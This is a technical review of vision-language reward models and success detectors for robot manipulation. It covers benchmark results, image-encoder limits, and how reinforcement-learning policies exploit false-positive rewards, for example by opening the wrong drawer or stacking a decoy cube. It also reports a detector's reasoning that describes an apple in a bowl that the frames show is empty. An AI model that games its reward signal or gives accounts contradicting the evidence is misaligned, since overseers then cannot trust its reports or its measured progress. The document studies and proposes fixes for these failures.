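A robot can fail to put a cup on a plate even when the final camera image looks almost right. It may have picked up the wrong cup, left the right one balanced on the plate's rim, or set it down behind the plate, where the two overlap in a front camera's view. It may also have placed the cup correctly but knocked over a glass on the way. In that case, the final image can match the instruction, and only earlier frames show the mistake.

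### An early success detector

A success detector is a reward model that outputs only yes or no. An early study of VLMs as success detectors gave encouraging results. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) turned each task into a question, such as whether the robot had inserted the small gear. They fine-tuned Flamingo, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, on about 100,000 demonstrations of a real robot arm inserting or removing a small, medium or large gear. They compared it with image classifiers that DeepMind's robotics team had built separately for each of the six tasks.

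The training images all came from a camera at the front of the robot's basket. Du and colleagues then switched to a camera at the back, or added two pegs and a board to the scene. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes that a detector recognises and the share of failures that it recognises. A detector that always gives the same answer gets 50 percent.

| Test | Inserting, classifiers | Inserting, Flamingo | Removing, classifiers | Removing, Flamingo |
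|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual camera | 98–99% | 94–96% | 97–99% | 82–87% |
| Back camera | 51–78% | 90–91% | 54–86% | 76–79% |
| Extra objects | 72–89% | 91–96% | 92–94% | 82–85% |

With the new camera, Flamingo dropped 5 to 8 percentage points and the classifiers dropped 12 to 48. The figures for the usual camera include the training episodes, so some of each drop may come from judging unfamiliar episodes rather than from the new view, but the difference between Flamingo and the classifiers is still large. Although Flamingo was more stable, the classifiers remained more accurate at judging removals when there were extra objects in the basket.

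These results are less informative about lookalike states. People had labelled every demonstration for all six tasks, so a video of the robot inserting the small gear also served as a failure at inserting the large one. Many of the failures were therefore probably competent demonstrations of some other task. A gear on the wrong peg or still in the basket is easier to recognise as a failure than one that is nearly in place.

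Flamingo also needed training on the domain. Its balanced accuracy on first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks was 50 percent without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised it to 99 percent on the training videos but only 62 percent on new ones. In a simulated house, it reached 59 percent on tasks it hadn't been trained on. Disagreement between human raters limits accuracy there to around 88 percent.

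### Failures from fourteen sources

Many later benchmarks create failures by editing a successful recording or changing its instruction, which can leave traces that a detector learns to recognise. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) instead contains 2,197 attempts collected from 14 public sources, 12 of them real-world. Three quarters of the failures were not staged. Thirteen detectors judged whether the robot had succeeded from the instruction and the recording of each finished attempt.

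The best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, so it was wrong in roughly one case in four. Newer models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which did well on RoboValue, were not among the thirteen. The results for six of the sources show how much the kind of failure matters:

| Source and its failures | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B | RoboReward-8B | Mean of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
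| RoboFAC: staged errors of grasp, angle or position | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| PhAIL: moving items between bins, mostly timeouts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| BDV2-Fail: wrong object, or wrong state or placement | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| RoboArena: robot stopped about a quarter or half of the way through | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| RH20T: robot faults, and completed attempts that missed the goal | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
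| REASSEMBLE: precise assembly | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that detectors do well when the outcome depends on which object moved, and badly when it depends on physical contact, such as whether a peg is fully in its hole. REASSEMBLE fits this explanation, but RoboFAC fits it less well. RoboFAC's failures include bad grasps and misplaced objects, but Gemma got nearly all of them right. A person made those mistakes on purpose, which may have made them easier to see.

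Navasardyan and colleagues also looked through some of the errors by hand, mostly Gemma's. The detectors usually caught a wrong object or colour, but usually missed an object released in the wrong place, a gripper that closed on nothing, and a grasp that slipped. Navasardyan and colleagues stress that this is an impression rather than a count. The pattern also doesn't hold for every reward model, since Robometer could barely tell the correct drawer of a cabinet from a wrong one. Neighbouring drawers look far more alike than, for example, an apple and a spoon.

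Gemma generates written reasoning before it answers, and this reasoning often mentions the decisive detail. In one video, a toy ends up at the mouth of a drawer. The reasoning mentions that the toy could be in the drawer or only at it, doesn't settle which, and ends with a verdict of success. In another, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl is empty in every later frame, but the reasoning describes the apple as clearly visible in the bowl.

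False positives of this kind are common in REFLECT, a small source of 30 scripted failures in a kitchen. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 18 as successes in the main test and 13 in a rerun with more deterministic settings. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to help, since Gemma wrote an average of 1,868 characters before its wrong answers and 1,464 before its right ones. Harder videos probably prompt longer texts, so this doesn't show that reasoning makes the answers worse.

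Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini draw a box around the region that would settle the outcome, without telling it the outcome, and then judge the video cropped to that box. Cropping raised average balanced accuracy by 2.3 points, correcting 223 judgements but spoiling 160. The gain was largest, at 10.7 points, in a simulated source where the decisive object is small and the view is wide. Gemma, given the same boxes, showed no improvement on that source.

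### Careless behaviour that ends well

All of these tests measure only whether the robot succeeded, but people also care about how it behaved along the way. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared reward models with human judgements of both. They tested three earlier models built by quite different methods: ReWiND, which they trained on a large collection of expert robot demonstrations; GVL, with GPT-5 as its VLM; and the 8-billion-parameter Robo-Dopamine, which received a picture of the goal.

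The videos came from RoboArena, a project in which several laboratories run the same robot with different policies. Tian and colleagues used 723 tasks with two to six attempts each. A human evaluator scored every attempt from 0 to 100 and, for one pair of attempts, explained which was better and why. The reasons included unstable grasps, risky contact and shortcuts. For every pair with different human scores, Tian and colleagues checked whether the reward model ranked the two attempts in the same order as the evaluator, which random guessing would do half of the time.

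On picking and placing, the three models agreed with the evaluators on 72 to 77 percent of pairs. Agreement fell to roughly 60 to 65 percent for pouring and turning objects to a new position, and to 52 to 62 percent for using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard. The figures for the harder tasks are rough because there were only 30 pouring tasks and 47 tool tasks, compared with 427 picking tasks.

Tian and colleagues describe the models as systematically over-rewarding bad behaviour. The agreement figures can't establish this on their own, because a model also gets a pair wrong if it scores the better attempt too low. The paper doesn't report how often each model over-rewarded each kind of task. The evidence for over-rewarding comes from individual videos. In one, a robot is told to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting the bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but all three models' scores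 keep rising. In another, a robot pours nuts onto a plate and some land beside it. The scores from GVL and ReWiND rise through the spill.

Tian and colleagues ranked attempts by adding up a model's scores for all the frames, which may also have caused some of the disagreement. GVL and ReWiND estimate progress, so the sum depends on how long the robot spends in a promising position. Suppose a careless robot scores 0.8 for eight frames and then spills everything, and the model correctly gives it 0 for the last two. Its total is 6.4. A careful robot whose score rises evenly from 0.1 to 1 over ten frames gets 5.5, so the careless attempt ranks higher even though the model detected the spill.

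The decline on harder tasks may also be due to pairs of attempts with close scores. A pair that the evaluator scored 10 and 15 counts as much as a pair scored 0 and 100. If the policies mostly failed at tasks with tools, many of those pairs would have had close scores, and even a good reward model would have agreed with the evaluator less often.

### Is missing failure data the cause?

Tian and colleagues blame the training data. Failures are expensive to collect on a real robot, and laboratories tend to discard them because most policies learn by imitating successes. A model trained mainly on successes can recognize progress, but its training data contain little evidence about which flaws people would reject. Like other critics of ReWiND's training, they argue that altered videos of successes cannot replace real mistakes.

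To support this, they added real failures to GVL's prompt without retraining any model. The simplest prompt contained written descriptions of common failures at the task, which a language model had condensed from the evaluators' comments, and it made little difference. Adding videos of such failures improved agreement with the evaluators by about 8 percent on picking, placing, pushing and pulling, where the mistakes tend to be obvious.

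The most detailed version also included a score for every frame of a failed attempt. No human scores of this kind existed, so Tian and colleagues had GVL score a pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that ranked the pair the same way the evaluator had. They then used the scores for the worse attempt as the example. This version improved agreement by about 10 percent even on pouring and tool use. In one video, when a robot dropped a whiteboard wiper, GVL's score fell sharply at that moment only when the prompt included an example with frame scores.

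The experiment shows that examples of failure can help, but it is weaker evidence that their absence caused the errors. The examples came from the same tasks as the test videos, so they also gave GPT-5 information about the evaluators' criteria for those tasks. An equal number of successful examples from the same tasks would have been a useful control. If they had helped as much, the benefit would have come from information about the task rather than from examples of bad behaviour.

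*FailBench* gives reason to doubt the proposed remedy. It tested five detectors that had been fine-tuned to judge failures, and all five did worse than the general-purpose models they started from. RoboReward-8B scored 0.619, while its base model scored 0.675. Guardian scored 0.627 overall and its base model 0.629, but the gap widened to 0.596 against 0.639 when Navasardyan and colleagues excluded the two sources on which Guardian's developers had reported results. RoboFAC-7B labeled almost every attempt a failure, which is enough to explain its published accuracy of 80.6 percent, because 79.7 percent of the attempts in that test set were failures.

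These detectors had learned from failures, but often from only one robot or one way of producing mistakes. This is compatible with Tian and colleagues' argument, which is about real and varied failures. But it does show that a large supply of bad examples doesn't always make a reward model more reliable.

Cameras miss things such as force and touch, but Tian and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain the problem, because human evaluators judged the same behaviour well without sensing those either. Their argument is incomplete if the evaluators watched the robot in person, because someone in the room can see depth and see behind objects in a way that a fixed camera can't. A fairer comparison would give people only the recorded video.

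### Does the image encoder register the difference?

The encoder may also discard evidence that is in the image. If a cup on a plate and a cup behind a plate produced identical embeddings, the rest of the model could not learn to tell them apart, however many examples it was trained on.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) made this explanation popular at a time when most open VLMs used CLIP as their image encoder. It searches large image collections for pairs that CLIP embeds almost identically (cosine similarity above 0.95) but DINOv2 embeds differently (below 0.6). DINOv2 was trained on images without captions and tends to preserve more visual detail. The researchers wrote questions about 150 such pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model passed a pair only if it answered correctly for both images, so guessing would pass 25 percent of them.

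People answered 95.7 percent of the individual questions correctly. Of the VLMs, only GPT-4V and Gemini passed more than 25 percent of the pairs. The researchers then sorted the differences into nine types and tested ten CLIP-style encoders on 15 pairs of each. Larger encoders and more training data helped with colour and the state of an object but didn't solve the other seven types. No encoder passed more than a third of the pairs that differed in position. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two VLMs built on CLIP, tended to fail on the same types as CLIP.

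A few months earlier, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) had tested position more directly in *What's "up" with vision-language models?* They photographed the same objects in different arrangements, such as a dog under a table and then on top of it. All 18 models they tested did poorly. Kamath and colleagues also found that LAION-2B, a popular collection of captioned images, contains little reliable information about spatial relations, so training on it does little to teach models those relations. Giving more weight to captions with prepositions wasn't enough to fix the problem.

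However, similar embeddings don't prove that the encoder has lost the difference. Suppose that a cup on a plate has the embedding (1, 0.16) and a cup behind the plate has (1, −0.16). The cosine similarity of the two is

(1 − 0.16²) / (1 + 0.16²) ≈ 0.95

If the goal text has the embedding (1, 0), its similarity to both the success image and the failure image is 0.987, so a similarity reward can't distinguish them. But the second coordinate is positive for one image and negative for the other, so a function that uses only that coordinate can separate them.

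Later studies found cases like this in real models. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) reports that CLIP's encoder often captures the visual information a question requires, but the comparison with the text fails to extract it. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared open VLMs with direct readouts of their own encoders on tasks such as judging depth or finding the same point in two pictures. The VLMs did much worse than the readouts, and sometimes no better than chance. The information remained accessible throughout the network, but the language model didn't use it well. According to the paper's project page, fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning either the encoder or the connecting layer.

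*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) provides similar evidence from robots. It trains linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal features, to predict whether a simulated attempt will succeed, without changing the network itself. Features from CLIP, DINOv2 and two robot policies all predicted the outcome much better than the task's identity, the elapsed time or the arm's position did. For one of the policies, Pi0.5, the probe correctly ordered about 92 percent of pairs of attempts at the same task and time step. With shuffled training labels, it did no better than chance.

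That result suggests that encoders can capture some differences between success and failure, but it doesn't show whether they can do so for near misses. The 92 percent figure is for a policy trained on robot data, not for CLIP, and a probe can predict failure from an arm moving the wrong way without detecting whether a peg is fully inserted.

In the GVL experiment, GPT-5's encoder was the same with and without examples of failure in the prompt. If the examples made GVL's score fall when the wiper dropped, the image features must have contained some sign of the drop even without the examples.

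Developers who fine-tune only part of a model are guessing where it loses information. Du and colleagues trained Flamingo's visual layers and left its language layers unchanged. *RoboJev* (2026), an open success detector, does the opposite and keeps the image encoder frozen. This approach can correct a language model that ignores a visible detail, but it can't restore a detail that the encoder has removed.

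### Easy pictures and current models

The strongest models now answer most simple questions about images correctly, so the failure rates from 2023 and 2024 are out of date. The mistakes these models still make are mostly visual. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, some with images and some without. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right on repeated tries and on closely related versions of a question.

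Visual perception errors made up 73 percent of wrong answers across the exam. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols, which is consistent with Gemma writing at length before its wrong verdicts. The 73 percent share partly reflects which questions the researchers chose, because they kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong. The exam doesn't use robot videos, but the mug question resembles a reward model's task of basing its answer on a small detail in an otherwise ordinary picture.

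The category "visual perception" also doesn't show where in the model the error arises. A model could miscount the mugs because its encoder represented the steam poorly, or because the encoder represented it well but the language model didn't use that information.

### How to find the cause

A wrong score for a lookalike state can have three causes. The image may not show the difference, the encoder may drop it, or the rest of the model may receive it but not connect it to the instruction. Matched pictures can separate these causes. For the cup, an engineer would photograph it on the plate and behind the plate, with the same camera, light and background, and repeat this in many scenes. The engineer would then test whether people who see only those images, a simple readout trained on the encoder's features, and the reward model can each tell the pictures apart.

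| Cause | People | Encoder readout | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image doesn't show the difference | Fail | Fail | Fails |
| The encoder drops it | Succeed | Fails | Fails |
| The model doesn't connect it to the instruction | Succeed | Succeeds | Fails |

Engineers should test the readout on scenes outside its training data and check that its accuracy falls to chance when they shuffle the labels, as the probing study did. A failed readout is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Trying a more flexible readout, or the same readout on DINOv2, would make the conclusion more reliable.

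If the readout succeeds and the reward model fails, changing the instruction shows whether the wording affects the score. The first picture should score higher for "put the cup on the plate", and the second should score higher for "put the cup behind the plate". *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) applies sensitivity and invariance tests to optical illusions, and many VLMs give the same answer even after an edit reverses the relevant fact. A reward model that prefers the same picture under both instructions may be responding to how often cups sit on plates in its training data.

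*FailBench* has no encoder readout, so any of the three causes could explain the near-chance results on assembly. In another of its examples, a robot tries to pick up some grapes, but its gripper never closes. From one camera the grapes appear to be between the jaws, while two other cameras show them still on the table. Gemma received all three views and answered that the attempt had succeeded. The images showed the failure, so the remaining possible causes of this error are the encoder and how Gemma used its output.

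## What happens when a robot is trained on such a reward?

In reinforcement learning, the damage from a wrong score depends on how easily the policy can reach the overrated outcome and on what the policy would otherwise have done.

### False positives and missed successes

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied the two kinds of error in games rather than on robots. They used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game; Minigrid, where the agent must touch objects in a given order; and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. The agent worked through a list of instructions such as "climb down the middle ladder". For each one it received a reward, up to a maximum total, based on the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the current frame and the instruction. The researchers had fine-tuned CLIP on expert play from each game.

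Each score in the table combines the success rates on the individual instructions. The scales differ between games, so only scores in the same column are comparable. The novelty bonus rewards the agent for seeing new things and does not use a VLM.

| Added to the game's own reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
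| CLIP reward | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| CLIP reward with threshold, once per instruction | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| The same, reduced for frequent signals | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| The same, plus novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In all three games, agents did worse with the plain CLIP reward than with no added reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, they earned rewards for falling off cliffs. The Crafter result is striking because 98 percent of the matches that the fine-tuned model reported on its test data were correct. Huang and colleagues explain that an agent in training gets into situations unlike those in the test data. They also admit that a fixed list of instructions is a poor fit for Crafter because it doesn't tell the agent what to do when a zombie attacks. CLIP therefore isn't responsible for the whole drop in performance.

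To separate false positives from other problems, one experiment replaced CLIP with a simulated reward based on the agent's exact position in Montezuma's Revenge. Agents with only a novelty bonus always learned to reach the exit, and adding a perfect instruction reward helped them learn faster. When the reward also gave small amounts for coming near the right place, 73 percent reached the exit. When it ignored the order of the instructions, only 17 percent did, because agents kept walking to the locked door without the key. The agents with only the novelty bonus were never rewarded for following an instruction, which is an extreme case of missed successes, but they still did better than the agents with false positives.

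Another test either removed the reward from some correct places or added a reward of 0.1 in wrong places. False positives again did more damage, but the two errors weren't evenly matched because the false rewards covered a percentage of the whole map, which contains far more places than the list of instructions.

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect false positives to do more harm than missed successes. They treat the learned reward as an estimate of how much reward the agent can still earn from a state. If the model treats a cup behind the plate as a finished task, this estimate is too high, because the robot still has to pick the cup up again. An upper bound on the resulting loss has two parts. The first adds up the underestimates along the path of the best possible policy, which training doesn't change. The second adds up the overestimates in the states that the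 learning policy visits, and it can keep growing because training draws the policy towards overrated states. The argument only compares upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that every false positive does more harm than every missed success.

Their remedy pays a reward of 1 only once per instruction, when the similarity passes a threshold. They choose the threshold from correct examples, with the aim that at least 90 percent of correct matches still pass. A further version reduces the reward for signals that occur too often:

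r = max(1[p ≥ q̂] − f, 0)

Here p is the similarity score, q̂ is the threshold, and 1[p ≥ q̂] is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The last term, f, is the share of time steps in the previous round of training at which the model classified the instruction as fulfilled. If CLIP detected "climbing the ladder" in 30 percent of the steps, the reward for it drops to 0.7.

The threshold more than doubled the score in Minigrid. Reducing frequent signals helped further there but hurt in Crafter, where the agent has to drink water repeatedly to survive. When combined with the novelty bonus, the full method clearly beat the bonus alone only in Montezuma's Revenge. In Minigrid the two were about equal, and in Crafter the agent did much better without CLIP.

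A threshold works best against errors with low scores. It can't remove a false positive that scores as high as a real success.

### Success and wrong-object failures rise together

Wrong-object failures can score that high. *Robometer* describes a test in which a physical robot arm had to move a bowl from a dish rack to a table. The pretrained policy succeeded 20 percent of the time. After about 40 minutes of reinforcement learning, success was 85 percent with Robometer's reward and 55 percent with RoboReward-4B's. RoboReward often gave its top grade when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Each figure comes from only 20 test trials, so the difference is 17 successes against 11.

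RoboReward's policy still improved from 20 to 55 percent, which would look satisfactory judged by success rate alone. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo and colleagues examined what such an improvement can hide. They trained simulated robot policies on frozen reward models and classified every outcome using the simulator's physical state, which was not an input to the reward models.

In the drawer task, the drawer above the requested middle one starts partly open. A wrong-object failure is an attempt that fails the task but pulls the upper drawer out by more than another 20 millimetres. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations only. It succeeded in 17.2 percent of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. Each training run then used 5,040 attempts. The table shows the average change in percentage points:

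| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's true measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

With Robometer, success and wrong-object failures both rose in each of five training runs. With the true reward, success rose at least as much, but the change in wrong-object failures was small enough to be chance. Only the reward differed, so it must have caused the difference. Three more runs with each of these two rewards gave a similar result. Over all eight runs with each reward, Robometer produced 8.3 percentage points more wrong-object failures than the true reward, with a 95 percent interval of 5.0 to 11.6.

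Robometer's published recipe subtracts 1 at every step, adds the predicted progress, and ends the attempt once the predicted probability of success passes 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, 89 percent of wrong-object failures crossed this threshold, but only 73 percent of successes did. Attempts on the wrong drawer also crossed it earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for the right drawer. Since every further step lowers the total reward, opening the wrong drawer could earn a higher reward than opening the right one. The upper drawer's head start may explain part of the time difference.

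Luo and colleagues repeated the drawer experiment with a different starting policy, which earlier training had already exposed to learned rewards. Training with Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8, whereas the true reward raised only success. They also tracked individual test scenes before and after training. With Robometer, the policy mostly replaced ineffective attempts with effective ones, some of them on the wrong drawer. Across five runs, 302 attempts that had failed for reasons other than a wrong object became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 former successes became wrong-object failures.

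The behaviour carried over to a physical Franka arm. Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on it without further training, with 120 trials per condition. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 percent of trials, compared with 24.2 percent after training on Robometer and 10.0 percent after training on the true reward. The two trained groups differed by 14.2 points, with a 95 percent interval from 4.2 to 25.0, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Success rose in both groups, from 10.8 percent to 17.5 percent with Robometer and 20.0 percent with the true reward.

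### How a good AUROC hides the problem

Robometer's overall AUROC of .850 on the starting policy's attempts wouldn't have raised much suspicion, although the AUROC against wrong-object failures was only .539.

The overall figure is a weighted average. If S stands for successes, W for wrong-object failures, N for other failures and F for all failures, then

AUROC(S, F) = λ · AUROC(S, W) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(S, N)

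where λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. The starting policy had 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so λ = 72/424 ≈ 0.17. The AUROC against the other failures was .914, which gives

0.17 × .539 + 0.83 × .914 ≈ .850

Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about .76. The experiment with the second starting policy came close to this. Across almost 21,000 attempts before and during training, the overall AUROC was .813, but the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures was .372, below chance. In 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest, the robot had opened the wrong drawer.

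Luo and colleagues then scored the same videos with different instructions. For attempts that opened the middle drawer, Robometer's average score was 0.68 with "open the middle drawer", 0.75 with "open the top drawer" and 0.01 with "pick up the cup". Its score therefore depends on the kind of task in the instruction, but hardly on which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward-8B had the same weakness.

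### Which outcomes become more frequent

Training didn't shift the robot from the wrong drawer to the right one, even though Robometer scored successes slightly higher than wrong-object failures on average. The reason is easier to see in a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards a policy for its score and penalises it for moving away from its starting behaviour.

Let qᵢ be the probability of execution i under the starting policy, pᵢ its probability after training and rᵢ its reward. Training maximises

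Σ pᵢrᵢ − β Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. A large β keeps the two close together. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, setting the derivative with respect to pᵢ to zero gives

rᵢ − β log(pᵢ/qᵢ) = constant, so pᵢ = qᵢ exp(rᵢ/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every execution becomes more or less frequent according to the exponential of its reward.

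To get the new share of a whole class of outcomes, such as wrong-object failures, we multiply its old share by the average of exp(r/β) within the class and divide by the average over all executions. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the share changes by a factor of roughly

1 + (mean reward of the class − mean reward of all executions) / β

A class therefore grows if its mean reward is above the overall mean. It doesn't have to score higher than the successes.

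In the drawer task, the mean reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. These figures imply a mean of about 0.18 for the other failures. The next table applies the formula with β = 1. Its values are approximate because they use the exponential of each class's mean reward instead of the average of the exponentials of the individual rewards.

| Outcome | Starting share | Mean reward | Share × exp(reward) | New share |
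|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 0.326 | 23.2% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 0.260 | 18.4% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 0.822 | 58.4% |

The shares of successes and wrong-object failures both grow, while the share of other failures shrinks. With β = 0.5, which lets the policy change more, the same calculation gives 30 percent successes, 23 percent wrong-object failures and 47 percent other failures. The measured shares after training on Robometer were 27, 25 and 48 percent.

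For a more careful comparison, Luo and colleagues reweighted the 512 individual starting attempts, choosing β so that the average reward rose as much as it had in training. This predicted a rise of 9.7 percentage points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The measured rises, averaged over eight runs, were 10.0 and 10.2. The prediction for wrong-object failures was too low, possibly because reweighting can only change how often existing behaviours occur, whereas training can also create new ones.

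Stronger optimization can lower the success rate. As optimization strengthens, the exponential gives more weight to the highest rewards, so the class with most of the top scores comes to dominate even if its average reward is ordinary. Luo and colleagues saw this in a simpler set-up, where training only chose among 24 fixed noise patterns that a frozen policy turned into movements. In one drawer run with Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. Training on the true reward instead raised successes to 54.

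The simpler set-up also included LIV, the similarity reward trained on human videos. In the stacking task, when the decoy was a clearly different blue cube, all four LIV runs produced more wrong-object failures and fewer successes. In the drawer task, none of the six LIV runs showed a clear rise in wrong-object failures. Overall, these failures clearly increased in 11 of 20 runs with Robometer or LIV, so this kind of exploitation isn't inevitable.

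### Predicting the outcome in stacking

Luo and colleagues tested whether the rule could predict this on their stacking task, where the robot must put the red cube, not the decoy, on a wooden block. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so when the cubes swapped places, it mostly switched to stacking the other one. Such a policy can't easily turn a failed grasp into a correct stack without also choosing a position. Stacks of the decoy therefore compete with stacks of the target, so the relevant comparison is between their mean rewards.

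When the decoy was nearly red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whether that cube was the target or the decoy. Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase if the decoy stood in that position, but not if the target did. They also predicted no increase when the target stood in the first position and training mixed near-red and blue decoys, because Robometer distinguished the blue cube from the target better, which made the target's position more rewarding on average.

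All three predictions were correct. With the near-red decoy in the favoured position, training on Robometer's reward raised wrong-object stacks from 20 to 69 percent, while training on the true reward eliminated them. In the other two arrangements, Robometer's reward also eliminated them, and success reached 88 and 84 percent. Swapping two cubes was therefore enough to make the same reward model harmful to training instead of helpful.

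### A check before training

The rule requires only attempts by the starting policy, so an engineer can apply it before any training. The engineer runs the policy once to collect a set of attempts, labels each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores them all with the reward model. If the wrong-object failures have a higher mean reward than the attempts they are compared with, training will probably make wrong-object failures more frequent.

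| Task and reward | Mean, wrong-object | Mean, success | Mean, all attempts | Prediction | Wrong-object rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.32 | Rise | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.79 | Rise | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.63 | Rise | 14% → 25% |
| Stacking, decoy in favoured position | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.33 | Rise | 20% → 69% |
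| Stacking, target in favoured position | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.34 | No rise | 18% → 0% |

Luo and colleagues applied the check to nine studies, and it predicted the result correctly in all of them. They made seven of the predictions before training; the first row of the table is one of the two exceptions. The studies cover only two tasks and share several starting policies, so they are not nine fully independent tests.

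Using the check correctly also requires knowing which attempts compete. In the last row, wrong-object stacks disappeared even though they scored 0.52, well above the average of 0.34 for all attempts. An engineer who applied the drawer version of the rule would have predicted a rise. Luo and colleagues avoided this error because they had noticed that the stacking policy chose by position. With a less familiar policy, the right comparison may be harder to identify.

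The check took 120 to 512 labelled attempts in these studies. A simulator can supply the labels, or a person can label videos of a real robot. Luo and colleagues used Robometer to score the Franka videos of the starting policy, and the average score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all attempts. The check therefore gives a warning on real images too, although they did not train a policy on rewards from the real robot.

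### Putting the other objects back

If the check predicts a problem, the engineer has to change the reward. Luo and colleagues' repair removes the credit a policy gets for moving objects the instruction doesn't name. After each simulated attempt, they restore the saved state for each of Robometer's eight input frames. They return every unnamed object to its initial position but leave the robot and the named objects unchanged. Then they render the frames again and score them with the same Robometer and instruction.

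If the robot has opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its original position and the middle drawer still closed, so the attempt no longer looks like a success. On the starting policy's attempts, the mean reward for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. The mean for successes fell only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.61.

Training on the re-rendered reward raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as training on the true reward. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had produced 69 percent wrong-object stacks, the re-rendered reward produced none, and success rose from 19 to 82 percent. On the Franka arm, policies trained on the re-rendered reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials, compared with 24.2 percent for policies trained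 on ordinary Robometer, and succeeded about as often as those policies.

To check whether rendering the frames again had itself improved the images, Luo and colleagues rendered them again without moving any objects back. Wrong-object failures rose on both tasks, so the improvement came from putting the objects back.

Three simpler repairs failed:

- **Less training.** Wrong-object failures increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point. Stopping early reduced the problem but also gave up much of the gain in success.
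- **Subtracting the score for the wrong instruction.** One might subtract the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer". But naming the top drawer raised the scores of attempts that had opened the middle one. The difference therefore ranked wrong-object failures above successes, with an AUROC of .19.
- **Giving no reward if any other object moves.** Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had also nudged another drawer by more than a millimetre. Training with this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 of 512.

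A classifier trained on the simulator's outcome labels did raise success when used as the reward. Starting from the policy with earlier exposure to learned rewards, the gain was 15.8 points, with no increase in wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave about the same result. But the classifier needed 384 labelled attempts at this one task, and people use pretrained rewards mainly to avoid collecting such labels.

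Re-rendering needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore a past state and move individual objects. A person or program must also decide which objects the instruction names. A real robot can use a policy trained this way in simulation, as the Franka trials show, but it can't re-render its camera images to undo a drawer's movement. The method also doesn't address failures with the correct object, such as a red cube balanced on the edge of the block. It could cause errors when a task requires moving something the instruction doesn't mention, such as a box that blocks the drawer, because the new images would show the box back in the way.

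Luo and colleagues' main experiments cover two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs for each reward. The robot trials cover only the drawer. They didn't train policies on newer reward models such as Flora-Rewarder, which was much better than Robometer at detecting a changed object in RoboValue. In both tasks, the decoy is a lookalike object that the robot can reach and move, unlike a wall colour or a change in lighting.

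### Background, lighting and viewpoint

A brief literature search found no experiment in which a robot policy learned to raise a pretrained visual reward by exploiting the background, lighting or camera viewpoint. Such an experiment may exist, but the closest published cases found all differ from it in some important way.

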